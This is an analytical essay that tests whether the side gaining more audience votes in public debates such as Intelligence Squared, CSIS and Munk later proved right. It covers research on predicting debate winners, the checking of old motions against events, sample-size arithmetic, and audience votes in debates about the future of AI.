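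### Predicting the winner from words, voices and faces

Several groups of researchers have tried to predict the winners of Intelligence Squared debates from the debaters' performances, which would not matter if the arithmetic alone decided the results. Neither side wins much more often than the other, so guessing works only about half the time. In the largest of these studies, the "for" side won 60 of the 118 debates.

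Zhang and colleagues studied how ideas pass between the two teams. For each team, they picked 20 words that it used much more than its opponents in the opening statements. In a debate on the prospects of millennials, for instance, the "for" side's words included "debt" and "boomer", and the "against" side's included "economy" and "volunteer". They then measured how much each team used its own and its opponents' words in the discussion. They also counted new words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other took up.

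Winners took up more of their opponents' new words than losers did, and there was weaker evidence that they moved further away from their own opening points. Taking up a word usually meant attacking the point behind it. Annotators judged that, of 50 cases, opponents challenged the point in 26 and supported it in 7, with the rest unclear or invalid. A statistical model using these measures picked the winner 63% of the time, or 65% when it used only the most predictive ones. A model using applause and laughter was right 60% of the time. Models using the number of words a team spoke or its choice of vocabulary did no better than chance.

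Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate the strength of a side's content from its style. Their program divides each of 118 debate transcripts into about 14 topics and labels every topic as strong or weak for each side. In a debate on the death penalty, the execution of innocent people might be a strong topic for abolition and a weak one for the other side. The program infers these labels itself, looking for those that, combined with features of the language such as pronouns, emotional words and questions, best explain who won. The researchers trained it on all the debates but one, had it predict the winner of the remaining one, and repeated this for every debate.

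The program correctly predicted the winner in 87 debates (73.7%), compared with 78 (66.1%) for a model that used only the language features. The gain was smaller with other settings. When the program started its search from random labels, it got about 80 right, although the differences between starting points were not statistically significant.

These results don't establish that better arguments win. The program learns to identify "strong" topics from the audience's votes, and in a new debate it infers strength from the language. It associates strong topics with "we", negative emotion and formal, concrete words, and weak ones with "you" and cheerful language. The program could therefore rate a debater who picked up these habits as strong even if their case were no better.

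Wang and colleagues therefore asked three people to rate the topics in 20 debates without knowing the results. The raters judged 44% of the coherent topics to be strong for the side that won and 30% strong for the side that lost. This is better evidence that content matters, since the raters read the arguments and could not hear the speakers' voices or the audience's reactions. But they agreed with one another only weakly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were also judging how strong the arguments seemed, so a rater could be impressed by the 4.1% error rate in capital convictions that one speaker cited in the death penalty debate without knowing whether it was correct.

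Delivery alone can predict winners about as well. For *A Multimodal Predictive Model of Successful Debaters* (2015), Brilman and Scherer collected 36 debates, dropped the six closest, and measured the voices, faces and word choices of 120 speakers in their opening and closing statements. Winners varied their pitch more, sounded less breathy and showed less joy than losers. They suggest that audiences assume a serious speaker has stronger arguments.

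The study's headline accuracy of 85% counts each undecided case as half right. The combined model picked the winner in 22 of the 30 debates, picked the loser in one and gave no decision in seven. Leaving out the words lowered the accuracy only to 83%. This doesn't show that arguments are unimportant, because the study measured words crudely, by counting those in categories such as emotion and perception, and ignored the discussion round, where Zhang and colleagues found their best predictors. Good speakers may also have good arguments, and a confident voice may partly reflect having them.

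The model's only wrong prediction was for the debate on breaking up the big banks. That debate is one of the six in which O'Connell's two rules give different winners, so the prediction would have been correct under the proportional rule.

None of the three studies uses the audience's first vote as a predictor. The underdog effect makes that vote an obvious predictor to compare with the speakers' words and voices. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the swing the debaters' performance explains.

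In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-4 judge written debates from debate.org, where readers vote for a winner. GPT-4 agreed with the readers in 86% of cases. Two of the researchers each judged 75 debates and agreed with the readers in 77% and 79%. Always picking the last speaker would have matched the readers' choice in about 68%, and the language models in the study also favoured the last speaker. Readers may like the last word, or the last speaker may benefit from having no reply to face. In either case, a model that learns to match such votes will also learn to favour the last speaker.

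*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) likewise scores models against a majority vote on which debater was more convincing. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) instead scores AI debaters by how far they shift the votes of three listeners per debate. When both sides argued reasonably well, the listeners relied more on their own beliefs about the motion than on the debaters' strategies.

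In all of this work, from the transcripts of 2016 to the AI debaters of 2025, the researchers treated whatever the audience, readers or listeners chose as the right answer. None of them checked a debate's winner against later events, so even a model that predicted every vote would not indicate which side was right.

### Whether the shifts last

Organisers take the second poll as soon as the debate ends, when the closing statements are fresh. One of Hanson's readers thought that votes cast then reflect which side's arguments listeners remember more of, and proposed polling them again a week or a month later. Intelligence Squared's individual records cover only the two polls on the night, so they cannot show how many people who changed their minds kept their new view.

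The best evidence on how long such shifts last comes from televised election debates. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) combines surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. Interviewers asked the same people before the election how they intended to vote and afterwards how they had voted. Sixty days before an election, 71% gave an intention that matched their eventual vote, and this share rose by 17 points by the last day.

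Le Pennec and Pons then studied 56 television debates in 31 of these elections. If a debate helps people make up their minds, those who state their voting intention just after it should match their final vote more often than those who state it just before. This comparison detects effects even when one debate helps the government and another helps the opposition, which would cancel out in an average of party support. Stated intentions match final votes steadily more often as a campaign goes on, but the debates were held different numbers of days before the election, so the researchers could separate the effect of the debates from this trend.

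The study found no lasting effect from the debates. In the three days after a debate, the share of matching answers was 0.7 percentage points lower than on the day of the debate, which was not a statistically significant difference. The data rule out an increase of more than about half a point, or 3% of the rise over the whole campaign. The result was the same for people who said they had watched debates, for the first debate of a campaign and for close races.

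Day-to-day changes in the candidates' predicted vote shares were about 1.4 points larger in the three days after a debate, although this estimate was only marginally significant. Le Pennec and Pons conclude that debates, if they have any effect, temporarily move a few voters away from their final choice.

Studies that survey people immediately after a debate find larger effects. Le Pennec and Pons cite a laboratory experiment in which 145 participants watched the last US presidential debate of 2004, and their opinions of the candidates changed considerably right afterwards. They also cite an online experiment in which media coverage affected ratings of the debaters, but only briefly. Their own finding of no effect within days fits with both. They point to one exception, parliamentary debates in low-income democracies, where voters had little other information about the candidates and debates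 substantially affected their choices.

Election debates differ from debates on a motion because viewers choose between candidates, often with long-standing party loyalties, and keep hearing about those candidates until election day. After a debate on end-of-life care, a listener may hear nothing more about the subject for months, so a new opinion could last longer or be forgotten. The exception in low-income democracies suggests that shifts are most likely to last where listeners knew little beforehand. The largest swings, which Drutman found on science and technology motions, might therefore be more likely to last.

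A swing that fades within a week could still favour the correct side, because the rule "trust the swing winner" uses only the votes cast that night. Fading matters more for the claim that debates educate their audiences. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded Intelligence Squared U.S., made a more modest version of that claim when he told Drutman that people who voted the same way twice often said they were surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable, a change that neither poll can record.

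## Debate motions that made predictions, checked against events

Nobody appears to have published a study that checks whether later events proved the winners of public debates right. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each analysed more than a hundred Intelligence Squared debates, but only to predict the votes. A rough check is still possible because many motions are now old enough to judge.

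Checking a debate against events requires two published votes and a motion that events could have proved wrong, and few debates have both. The motions with the clearest deadlines come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that has held debates about China's power since 2016. Most published votes are on vaguer motions from other series.

### Forecasts about China

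On 9 December 2020, two American political scientists debated whether China would use "significant military force against a country on its periphery" within five years. Oriana Skylar Mastro argued that it would, and M. Taylor Fravel that it would not. The announcement, CSIS's *China's Power* (2020), sets a deadline and comes close to defining what would count as significant force. It gives China's last significant uses of force as the border fighting with Vietnam in the 1980s and the 1988 clash at Johnson South Reef, but it calls the June 2020 fighting on the Indian border, which killed soldiers on both sides, a "skirmish".

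By that standard, "significant" means something worse than a deadly border brawl. Over the next five years, Chinese coastguard ships rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them, and Chinese and Indian troops fought again in December 2022. Nothing reached the level of 1988, so Fravel was right.

Four other CSIS motions have also passed their deadlines.

| Motion | Debated | Due | Outcome |
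|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping will make economic liberalisation a higher priority in his second term | November 2017 | October 2022 | Probably false |
| Xi will face a leadership challenge by 2025 | December 2019 | End of 2025 | False, on the public record |
| China will use significant force against a neighbour within five years | December 2020 | December 2025 | False |
| China will become the most influential external power in Afghanistan within two years | December 2021 | December 2023 | Not scorable |
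| China's military activity in the Taiwan Strait is likely to lead to a crisis or conflict in the next year or two | November 2022 | November 2024 | Probably false |

The liberalisation motion, from CSIS's *2017 ChinaPower Conference, Proposition 5* (2017), is about Xi's priorities, which outsiders can only infer from policy. During his second term, China gave foreign financial firms more access to its market, but it also banned most for-profit school tutoring and reined in its largest technology companies. In 2021, CSIS held a debate on whether "Beijing's crackdown on tech firms" would stifle innovation (*China's Power*, 2021). Most judges would probably say that liberalisation had not become a higher priority for Xi.

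The leadership motion, from CSIS's *China's Power* (2019), predicts a definite event, a challenge to Xi, but the Chinese Communist Party would try to hide one. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 and had faced no open challenge by the end of 2025. If colleagues had privately tried and failed to remove him, the motion would be true, but hardly anyone would know.

The Afghanistan motion doesn't say how to measure influence, so two careful judges could easily disagree about whether it came true. In 2023 China became the first country to send a new ambassador to Kabul under the Taliban, but Pakistan, Iran and Qatar also had strong claims to be the most influential outsider.

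The Taiwan motion appears in CSIS's *China's Power* (2022). Three months before the debate, China had fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. CSIS called those events a crisis in the title of a panel, *The Military Dimensions of the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis*, so they provide a standard for judging the next one. China held large exercises around the island in April 2023, May 2024 and October 2024, but analysts did not generally call any of them a fifth crisis. A judge who counted every large exercise would score the motion as true. The word "likely" also makes the motion hard to score, because a likely event can still fail to happen.

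Four of the five motions can be scored with some confidence, and all four predictions were wrong. Someone who always sided against the motion would have got all four right without hearing the debates. A rule based on the audience's vote deserves credit only if it beats that record.

CSIS's *China's Power* (2017) describes polls before and after each debate. In 2020, CSIS directed people to Twitter to vote, which limits what those votes could show because different people may answer the first and second polls.

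In one of the 2017 debates, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that the risk of war between the United States and China was growing, and Evan Medeiros of the political-risk firm Eurasia Group argued against him. Support for the motion rose from 40% to 51%, according to The Japan Times. The newspaper's article treated this as evidence that a group of Americans firmly believed the two countries would go to war, but the motion claimed only that the risk was growing. Someone who thought the yearly chance of war had risen from 1% to 2% should have voted for the motion but would still have expected peace, as would most people who voted against it. The absence of a war since 2017 therefore does not settle who was right.

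A motion debated on 15 December 2020 held that selective economic decoupling from the United States would set back China's rise as a high-tech leader. Fannin (2020), in *China Power Debate 2020*, announced that she had won by arguing that it would not. Scoring the motion would require knowing how Chinese technology companies would have done with free access to American chips, because they might have made more progress than they have.

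The programme and the record of a 2023 CSIS conference, both titled *China's Power* (2023), give different deadlines for a motion that China is more likely to blockade Taiwan than to invade it. The programme has "in the next five years" and the record has "in the next ten years", so a blockade in 2030 would meet only the second deadline. Several other CSIS motions are still open, including one in CSIS's *China's Power* (2025) that China will have greater global influence than the United States by 2030.

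### Scoring rules for nine older motions

The best single source for votes is Wolfe and Donvan (2011), *50 Debates*, a book marking the fiftieth debate of Intelligence Squared U.S. It prints the audience polls taken before and after each of the first 49 debates, held between September 2006 and May 2011. Most of the motions concern policy or values, such as whether to legalise a market for human organs. Others can't be checked without knowing what would have happened otherwise, such as the motion that President Obama's economic policies were working effectively. On a generous reading, seven motions made claims that later events could settle. Two later debates with published votes, a Munk Debate on the North American economy and an Intelligence Squared debate on US health care, bring the total to nine.

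None of the nine motions has a deadline, so the scoring uses a common one of ten years, which is long enough for most of the claims. Motions about wars instead resolve when American forces leave, which is a more natural end point. These rules were set in 2026, when the outcomes of the wars were already known, so hindsight may have influenced this exception, and its effect on the results is worth checking later.

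When the series debated the motion that America was finally winning the war in Iraq, its founder, Robert Rosenkranz, told the audience that winning meant at a minimum that there could be no sectarian violence or civil war when the United States left (KPBS, 2008). American troops left in December 2011. Sectarian bombings continued, and in June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. The motion fails Rosenkranz's test, although its supporters could fairly reply that it was about 2008, when violence had fallen sharply.

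Two motions concerned Afghanistan. The first, in October 2009, was that America "cannot and will not succeed in AfPak" (Afghanistan and Pakistan). The second, in November 2010, was that Afghanistan was a lost cause. In Intelligence Squared U.S.'s *Is Afghanistan a Lost Cause?* (2010), the journalist Peter Bergen, who spoke against the second motion, said it would be a "moral catastrophe" to let the Taliban take over, so whether they did is a reasonable test. They captured Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving, so both motions count as true.

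Bergen's side could object that the war was lost because the United States gave up. In its briefing for the debate, *Afghanistan Is A Lost Cause*, Intelligence Squared U.S. asked both whether the recent troop increase had failed and whether it was time to start pulling out. A listener could have voted against the motion because they thought the war was winnable with enough patience, and the events of 2021 do not refute that view.

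The motion that Russia "is becoming our enemy again" dates from October 2007. One test is whether an American law or official strategy named Russia as an adversary within ten years. By that test the motion counts as true, because the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, which covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, became law in August 2017.

The May 2009 motion that diplomacy with Iran was going nowhere is judged by whether an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme took effect within ten years. One did in January 2016, so the motion counts as false. It would count as true if the test were whether diplomacy produced a lasting settlement, because the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

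The motion "Global warming is not a crisis", debated in March 2007, depends partly on a forecast and partly on what counts as a crisis. A month earlier, the United Nations' climate panel had projected that the world would warm by about 0.2°C per decade. The motion would have looked right if warming had stalled, but by the end of 2017 the three hottest years on record were 2015, 2016 and 2017, so it counts as false. Someone who accepts the temperature record but doesn't think it amounts to a crisis will reject this verdict.

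In January 2010, the motion was that California was "the first failed state". This was literally false, because California still had courts, police and schools. If read as a warning about the state's finances, it implied a default or a federal rescue. Neither happened, and California ended the decade with a budget surplus.

The January 2014 motion that "Obamacare is now beyond rescue" is easier to score. It proved false, whether or not the law was good policy. The Affordable Care Act's health insurance marketplaces had opened three months earlier with a website that barely worked. But Congress tried and failed to repeal the law in 2017, and the Supreme Court rejected major challenges in 2015 and 2021. By January 2024, more than 20 million people had signed up for coverage through the marketplaces.

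The last of the nine motions, from November 2011, was that North America "faces a Japan-style era of high unemployment and slow growth" (Munk Debates, *North American Economy Debate*, 2011). US unemployment fell from above 8% at the time to 3.5% by the end of 2019. Growth averaged a little over 2% a year, which was slow by American standards but about twice as fast as Japan's in the 1990s. The motion predicted both high unemployment and slow growth, so it counts as false, even though the pandemic briefly pushed unemployment far above its 2011 level.

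This verdict is weak evidence of which side understood the economy better. Lawrence Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary, argued against the motion, and the economist Paul Krugman argued for it. In *Where Paul Krugman and I differ on secular stagnation and demand*, Summers recalls telling the audience that the United States had a serious shortage of demand, but one that should be easier to solve than Japan's. Krugman replied that they agreed "almost entirely on the economics". They differed largely over the phrase "Japan-style". Summers adds that he later took the danger of long-term stagnation more seriously than he had a few years before.

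### The votes and the outcomes

The table lists these verdicts alongside the votes, which are given in the order for, against and undecided. The motions in the last three rows can't be used to test whether the swing winner was right.

| Motion | Vote before | Vote after | Swing winner | What happened | Swing winner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not a crisis (2007) | 30 / 57 / 13 | 46 / 42 / 12 | For | Warming continued | Wrong |
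| Russia is becoming our enemy again (2007) | 41 / 23 / 36 | 47 / 41 / 12 | Against | US law named Russia an adversary | Wrong |
| America is finally winning the war in Iraq (2008) | 20 / 54 / 26 | 36 / 53 / 11 | For | Sectarian war after US withdrawal | Wrong |
| Diplomacy with Iran is going nowhere (2009) | 34 / 33 / 33 | 35 / 59 / 6 | Against | Agreement took effect in 2016 | Right |
| America cannot and will not succeed in AfPak (2009) | 48 / 25 / 27 | 43 / 45 / 12 | Against | Taliban took over in 2021 | Wrong |
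| California is the first failed state (2010) | 31 / 25 / 44 | 58 / 37 / 5 | For | No default or rescue | Wrong |
| Afghanistan is a lost cause (2010) | 46 / 23 / 31 | 51 / 36 / 13 | Against | Taliban took over in 2021 | Wrong |
| North America faces a Japan-style slump (2011) | 56 / 24 / 20 | 55 / 45 / – | Against | Unemployment fell | Right |
| Obamacare is now beyond rescue (2014) | 16 / 53 / 31 | 32 / 59 / 9 | For | The law survived | Wrong |
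| The 21st century will belong to China (2011) | 39 / 40 / 21 | 38 / 62 / – | Against | Open until 2100 | Not scorable |
| There is a growing risk of US-China war (2017) | 40 for | 51 for | Probably for | No war so far | Not scorable |
| The future of Western politics is populist, not liberal (2018) | 28 / 72 / – | 28 / 72 / – | None | No date or definition | Not scorable |

Two accounts of the slump debate together imply an opening vote of about 56% for the motion and 24% against. Dijkema's *Money Ain't a Thing* reports that 55% of the audience still backed the motion at the end and that the other side had won over the 20% who were undecided. Munk Debates reports that the pro side lost one point.

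The side that gained more support during the debate was right in two of the nine debates, those on Iran and the slump. The side with more support before the debate was right in six, and the side with more support afterwards was right in five. Always siding against the motion would also have been right in six.

Three of the swing winner's seven misses were about wars. In all three debates, the audience began gloomy and moved towards the side that was more hopeful about the war. Because these were New York audiences at the same series, within just over two years, hearing debates about two overlapping wars, it would be more accurate to count the three misses as one or two.

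The special deadline for wars affects the results even more. The American-backed government still held Kabul ten years after each Afghanistan debate, in October 2019 and November 2020. If every motion were judged after ten years, both Afghanistan motions would count as false.

| Rule | Wars resolve when US forces leave | Every motion resolves after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the swing winner | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
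| Trust the side ahead after the debate | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Trust the side ahead before the debate | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Always side against the motion | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

One reasonable change to the rules doubles the swing winner's hit rate and removes the earlier leader's advantage. Other changes would have the opposite effect. For instance, if the rules required a lasting settlement with Iran, the swing winner would be right only once in nine under the original deadlines. The swing winner doesn't look like a useful guide under any version of these rules, but the results don't justify predicting the opposite either.

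Another reason not to read too much into the poor record is that in eight of the nine debates the swing winner started with less support, as expected from the underdog effect. In those eight, the swing winner and the audience's opening view could not both be right. The figures of two and six therefore mostly reflect the single fact that the audience's opening view was usually correct.

A fairer test is to compare the gains of underdogs who were right with those of underdogs who were wrong. Under the original deadlines, three underdogs were right. Their gains exceeded the other side's by 25 points on Iran and 21 or 22 on the slump, but fell 15 points short on California, for an average lead of about 11. The six who were wrong led by an average of 17, and the side that denied a climate crisis had the largest lead, 31 points. Underdogs with better forecasts had no visible advantage, though three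 against six is a tiny comparison.

People nonetheless treated some of these votes as evidence about the world. Senator James Inhofe, the senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee, featured an account of the global warming debate on his website, according to a newspaper editorial that Wolfe and Donvan reprint. The editorial cautions that the audience may not have represented scientific or even American opinion. It also suggests that the people warning about climate change might win more debates if they showed a better sense of humour, which would probably help with audiences but has no bearing on whether their predictions are correct.

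The health care debate shows how misleading a declared winner can be. WAER (2014) and WAMC's *Debate* (2014) both report that the side arguing the law was beyond rescue won after support for its motion rose to 32%, while 59% opposed it. Most of the New York audience correctly thought the law could be saved.

Some of the printed votes may be wrong. The opening votes that Wolfe and Donvan give for a debate on aid to Africa add up to only 80%, and they date the 2010 Afghanistan debate to 2011. They also give the same opening vote for a 2007 debate on whether a booming China "spells trouble for America" as for the debate before it, which looks like a copying error. The nine exclude the China debate for that reason and because "trouble" is vague. Its final vote, 35% to 59% with 6% undecided, matches the one in Beach (2007), in *Beware the Dragon*, but Wolfe and Donvan give the same final vote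 for the Iran debate and for one on Hollywood films. Three identical results are possible, but an error in the Iran vote would matter because that debate is one of the swing winner's only two successes.

### How many debates a proper test would need

Nine debates are too few to settle the question, even if every verdict were beyond dispute. Swing winners were right in two of the nine, which is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 3% to 60% (a standard 95% confidence interval). If they were right half the time, there would still be about a 9% chance of their being right in two or fewer of nine debates.

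The number of debates needed depends on how large an effect one hopes to find. Let *h* be the true hit rate. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%, using a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time, the number of debates must be about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*h*(1 − *h*))) / (*h* − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect. If *h* is 0.6, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 debates. The number needed is about 47 if *h* is 0.7 and about 780 if it is 0.55, because halving the gap between *h* and 0.5 roughly quadruples it.

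The figure of 194 is higher than the roughly 150 needed for a one-sided test because it comes from a two-sided test, which allows for swing winners predicting worse than chance as well as better. A strong underdog effect combined with well-informed audiences would push the hit rate below 50%, so it makes sense to test for both possibilities.

The first 49 Intelligence Squared debates yielded seven usable motions in less than five years. At that rate, the series would need about 130 years to produce 194 usable motions and more than 30 years to produce 47. Pooling several series would help only if their motions were about different subjects. The same events would settle fifty debates about one war, so those debates would provide little more information than a single debate.

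The swing winner and the earlier leader were different sides in eight of the nine debates, and only those eight help compare them as predictors. The earlier leader was right in six of them. If the two were equally good predictors, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 29% of the time. When every prediction is given the same ten-year deadline, the split is four to four.

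### Wording, choice of motions and hindsight

Organisers fill halls by choosing motions that are bold, topical and hard to predict, which affects how the motions turn out. They don't choose motions that are almost certainly true, so the share of public debates in which audiences voted for the correct side doesn't show how they would do on easier questions.

Topical motions also tend to appear when the news is at its worst. Intelligence Squared debated California's failure during a budget crisis and Obamacare's during the troubled launch of its website, and the Munk Debates debated the slump after three years of high unemployment. In each case conditions later improved, as they often do after a low point. The headlines at the time supported the gloomier forecast, so an audience that judges forecasts by the latest news will repeatedly be too pessimistic.

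The 2012 Munk Debate on whether the European experiment has failed also has no clear outcome or swing winner. Many investors doubted at the time that the euro would survive. Opponents of the motion could cite the fact that no country has since left the currency and several have joined it, while supporters could cite Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020. The pro side's reported gain of one point is not enough to determine which side gained more.

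It is also unclear when some predictions should be judged. Two Intelligence Squared motions from 2015, "Bet on America" and one describing the United States and China as long-term enemies, have no end date, so supporters of either can always answer an unwelcome event by saying that it is too early to tell.

In November 1993 Vice President Al Gore and the businessman Ross Perot debated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on television. Perot warned that large numbers of factories and jobs would move to Mexico. Polls of viewers showed Gore as the clear winner, and Congress approved the agreement later that month. Economists have since generally found small effects on total American output and employment, but serious losses in some industries and towns that competed with Mexican imports. Gore has the better case on the national totals, but a textile worker who lost a job might reasonably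 side with Perot. The debate cannot be added to the nine even if national totals are the test, because viewers were polled on who won and the same audience did not vote twice.

Hindsight makes all of these judgements less reliable. After the fall of Kabul, "lost cause" looks like an obvious description of the war in 2010, but a judge writing in 2019 could have pointed to the surviving government and scored the motion the other way. A judge who knows the vote could also bend the scoring rule, perhaps without noticing, towards whichever result makes a better story.

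Separating the tasks would reduce this risk. One person could use the motions and opening speeches to write rules for deciding whether each prediction came true, without seeing the votes. Others could then judge the outcomes independently, before anyone matches them with the audience polls. Motions on which the judges disagreed would be marked as not scorable. The person writing rules for old debates would still know what happened. For new debates, the organisers could ask the two teams to agree on a rule before the debate starts.

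Agreement would be easier if the rule used more than one number. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) recommends replacing one large question with many small, precise ones. One of its examples is a bet about unemployment between the economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, which it argues should have included other measures, such as the share of the population in work. It also describes a similar attempt to test the argument between hawks and doves over the Iran nuclear deal. The article treats split decisions as useful because they suggest that neither side's view of the world was quite accurate.

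The slump motion would probably have produced one. Unemployment fell steadily until the pandemic, as Summers's side had reason to expect. But the share of American adults in work was about 63% before the financial crisis and had recovered only to about 61% by the end of 2019, partly because the population was ageing. The Federal Reserve also kept its main interest rate near zero until December 2015, four years after the debate, which looks much more like Japan's experience.

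## Audience votes on the future of artificial intelligence

Audiences at debates in 2011, 2016 and 2023 also voted, before and after the speeches, on what artificial intelligence (AI) will eventually do. In all three, the side that started behind gained more support between the votes, as the underdog effect would suggest. Trusting the swing winner would therefore mean backing a different side each time from trusting the side that led before the debate. Events have not settled any of the three motions, but the debaters also made smaller claims, some of which can be fairly tested against the AI of late 2026.

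### Traders vote on an intelligence explosion

In June 2011, Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Their subject was an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. The motion was that the first movers in such an explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

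In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) reported that Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson thought his win probably revealed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. In an earlier debate with Bryan Caplan, Hanson's votes had also risen relative to his opponent's, from 10 to 20, while Caplan's fell from 42 to 25.

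Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and Hanson won by one vote. A reader who had listened to the recording wrote that the number of undecided people had gone up. If all 20 were undecided, Yudkowsky's share of the original voters fell by 15 percentage points and Hanson's by 8, so Hanson won only because he lost less support. But if 13 of Yudkowsky's supporters and 7 of Hanson's had gone home, the totals would be the same without anyone changing their mind. If people left at random, the departures would favour Hanson at least that much about one time in six.

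Another reader saw the extra undecided voters as a good sign, reasoning that many people had arrived with firmer opinions than they could justify and became less sure after hearing arguments new to them. That would be a useful result of a debate, but it is lost when the votes are used only to determine a winner.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes a transcript of a debate in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement adding a few deep insights of its own to published research and building an AI able to reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten more major insights were needed. Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements, which leak from one team to another. He said that farming spread about as much through neighbours copying early farmers as through those farmers taking over territory, and that Edinburgh industrialised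 early but did not take over the world.

Hanson accepted that Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of happening and was worth working on, and said they disagreed only about how probable it was. The audience were traders, who work with odds and could easily have written down probabilities, but the organisers asked them for a yes or a no.

Hanson's view of leaks has held up so far. In late 2026 several companies have models of similar ability, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind. Nearly all the leading language models build on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, whereas Yudkowsky had compared AI projects to separate species that write their own code and borrow little from one another. Better algorithms have mattered a great deal since then, but so has a huge increase in computing power, although Yudkowsky had said that progress was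 not a matter of throwing computers at the problem.

Yudkowsky did better on whether a machine could have general intelligence. Hanson doubted it and thought a machine would need a vast store of particular knowledge. He spoke well of Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering such knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky answered that one core trick, learning, can supply the particulars in any field, and that an AI could "just download it from the Internet". Large language models do roughly that, since a single model learns from enormous amounts of text and can then write software, translate and prove theorems. Hanson can fairly reply that he had said machines would have to inherit what people already know, and that the text provides this knowledge.

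The motion is still unresolved. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so it is already helping to improve AI, but no laboratory comes close to controlling a large fraction of the world. Judging the motion would also require a definition of "quickly". When an audience member asked about speed, Hanson said that a year would be a long time in a world economy that doubled every month. By that standard, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable if progress accelerated.

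Readers of Hanson's post discussed delivery as well as arguments. One noticed that Hanson often summarised Yudkowsky's last point before answering it, while Yudkowsky did not do the same. Another said Hanson was much louder on the recording, probably because of where the microphones were. A third, who had needed at least 20 hours to get through the two men's earlier written debate, thought that Hanson's analogies were simpler and that Yudkowsky packed too much into a 90-minute event. When someone joked that Hanson had done well for a man defending the wrong position, another reader replied that this is "not much of a handicap" on subjects where human intuition is poor. Neither of them could show that Hanson's position was wrong, and neither could the voters.

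### The promise of AI in 2016

On 9 March 2016, hours after the program AlphaGo first beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Intelligence Squared U.S. held a debate in New York on the motion "Don't trust the promise of artificial intelligence". *How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics* (Matsakis, 2016) reports that before the debate, 30% of the hall were for the motion, 41% against and 29% undecided. Matsakis's full report for VICE gives the final vote as 59% for, 30% against and 11% undecided.

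The motion gained 29 points and its opponents lost 11, so the result doesn't depend on how the undecided are counted. At least 11 of every 41 opponents must have changed their position. Matsakis, one of the converts, had thought she knew enough about technology to vote against the motion, but by the end she no longer believed that AI would save the world "in any meaningful way".

The online vote went the other way, with 57 people for the motion and 87 against. This does not necessarily contradict the swing, because VICE reports only one online result, and measuring a swing requires votes from before and after the debate. Online voters may have begun even more strongly against the motion and moved towards it. The online sample was also small, at 144 people, and self-selected.

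The two speakers for the motion gave different reasons to distrust AI. Andrew Keen, a critic of internet culture, feared that AI would succeed, and asked what people would do when machines took over many or most jobs, including those of doctors and lawyers. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected to the near-religious story people told about AI, which he thought had little to do with the research. He added that people underrate how much AI relies on human data. Translation programs, for instance, learn from documents that bilingual people have already translated. A listener could therefore vote for the motion expecting AI to do either too much or less than promised.

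Lanier's point about data is the easiest to score, and he was right, since the language models of 2026 learned from a vast amount of human writing. The optimists on the other side have the better record on the abilities of AI. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. But one of the optimists, Martine Rothblatt, who runs a biotechnology company, promised that AI would replicate the human mind, which has not happened. The other, James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, said that AI would make possible "abundance and leisure for us all".

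Neither that abundance nor Keen's mass unemployment has arrived, and VICE's report gives no date for either prediction. Someone who took the motion to be about technical progress might now say the audience moved the wrong way, while someone who took it to be about leisure and plenty would say the audience was right to be suspicious. The swing was among the larger ones on record, but it is impossible to tell which reading of the motion the voters had in mind.

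### Is AI an existential threat?

On 22 June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the Munk Debates held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. In the first vote, the audience supported the motion 67% to 33%. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 92% of the audience also said they were prepared to change their minds, which the moderator called extraordinary.

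The voting system broke down at the end of the debate, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. The first result shown was 61% to 39%. According to a comment on von Wendt's post, the organisers later published a tally of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of −3% and a win for the con team, which fits the later tally.

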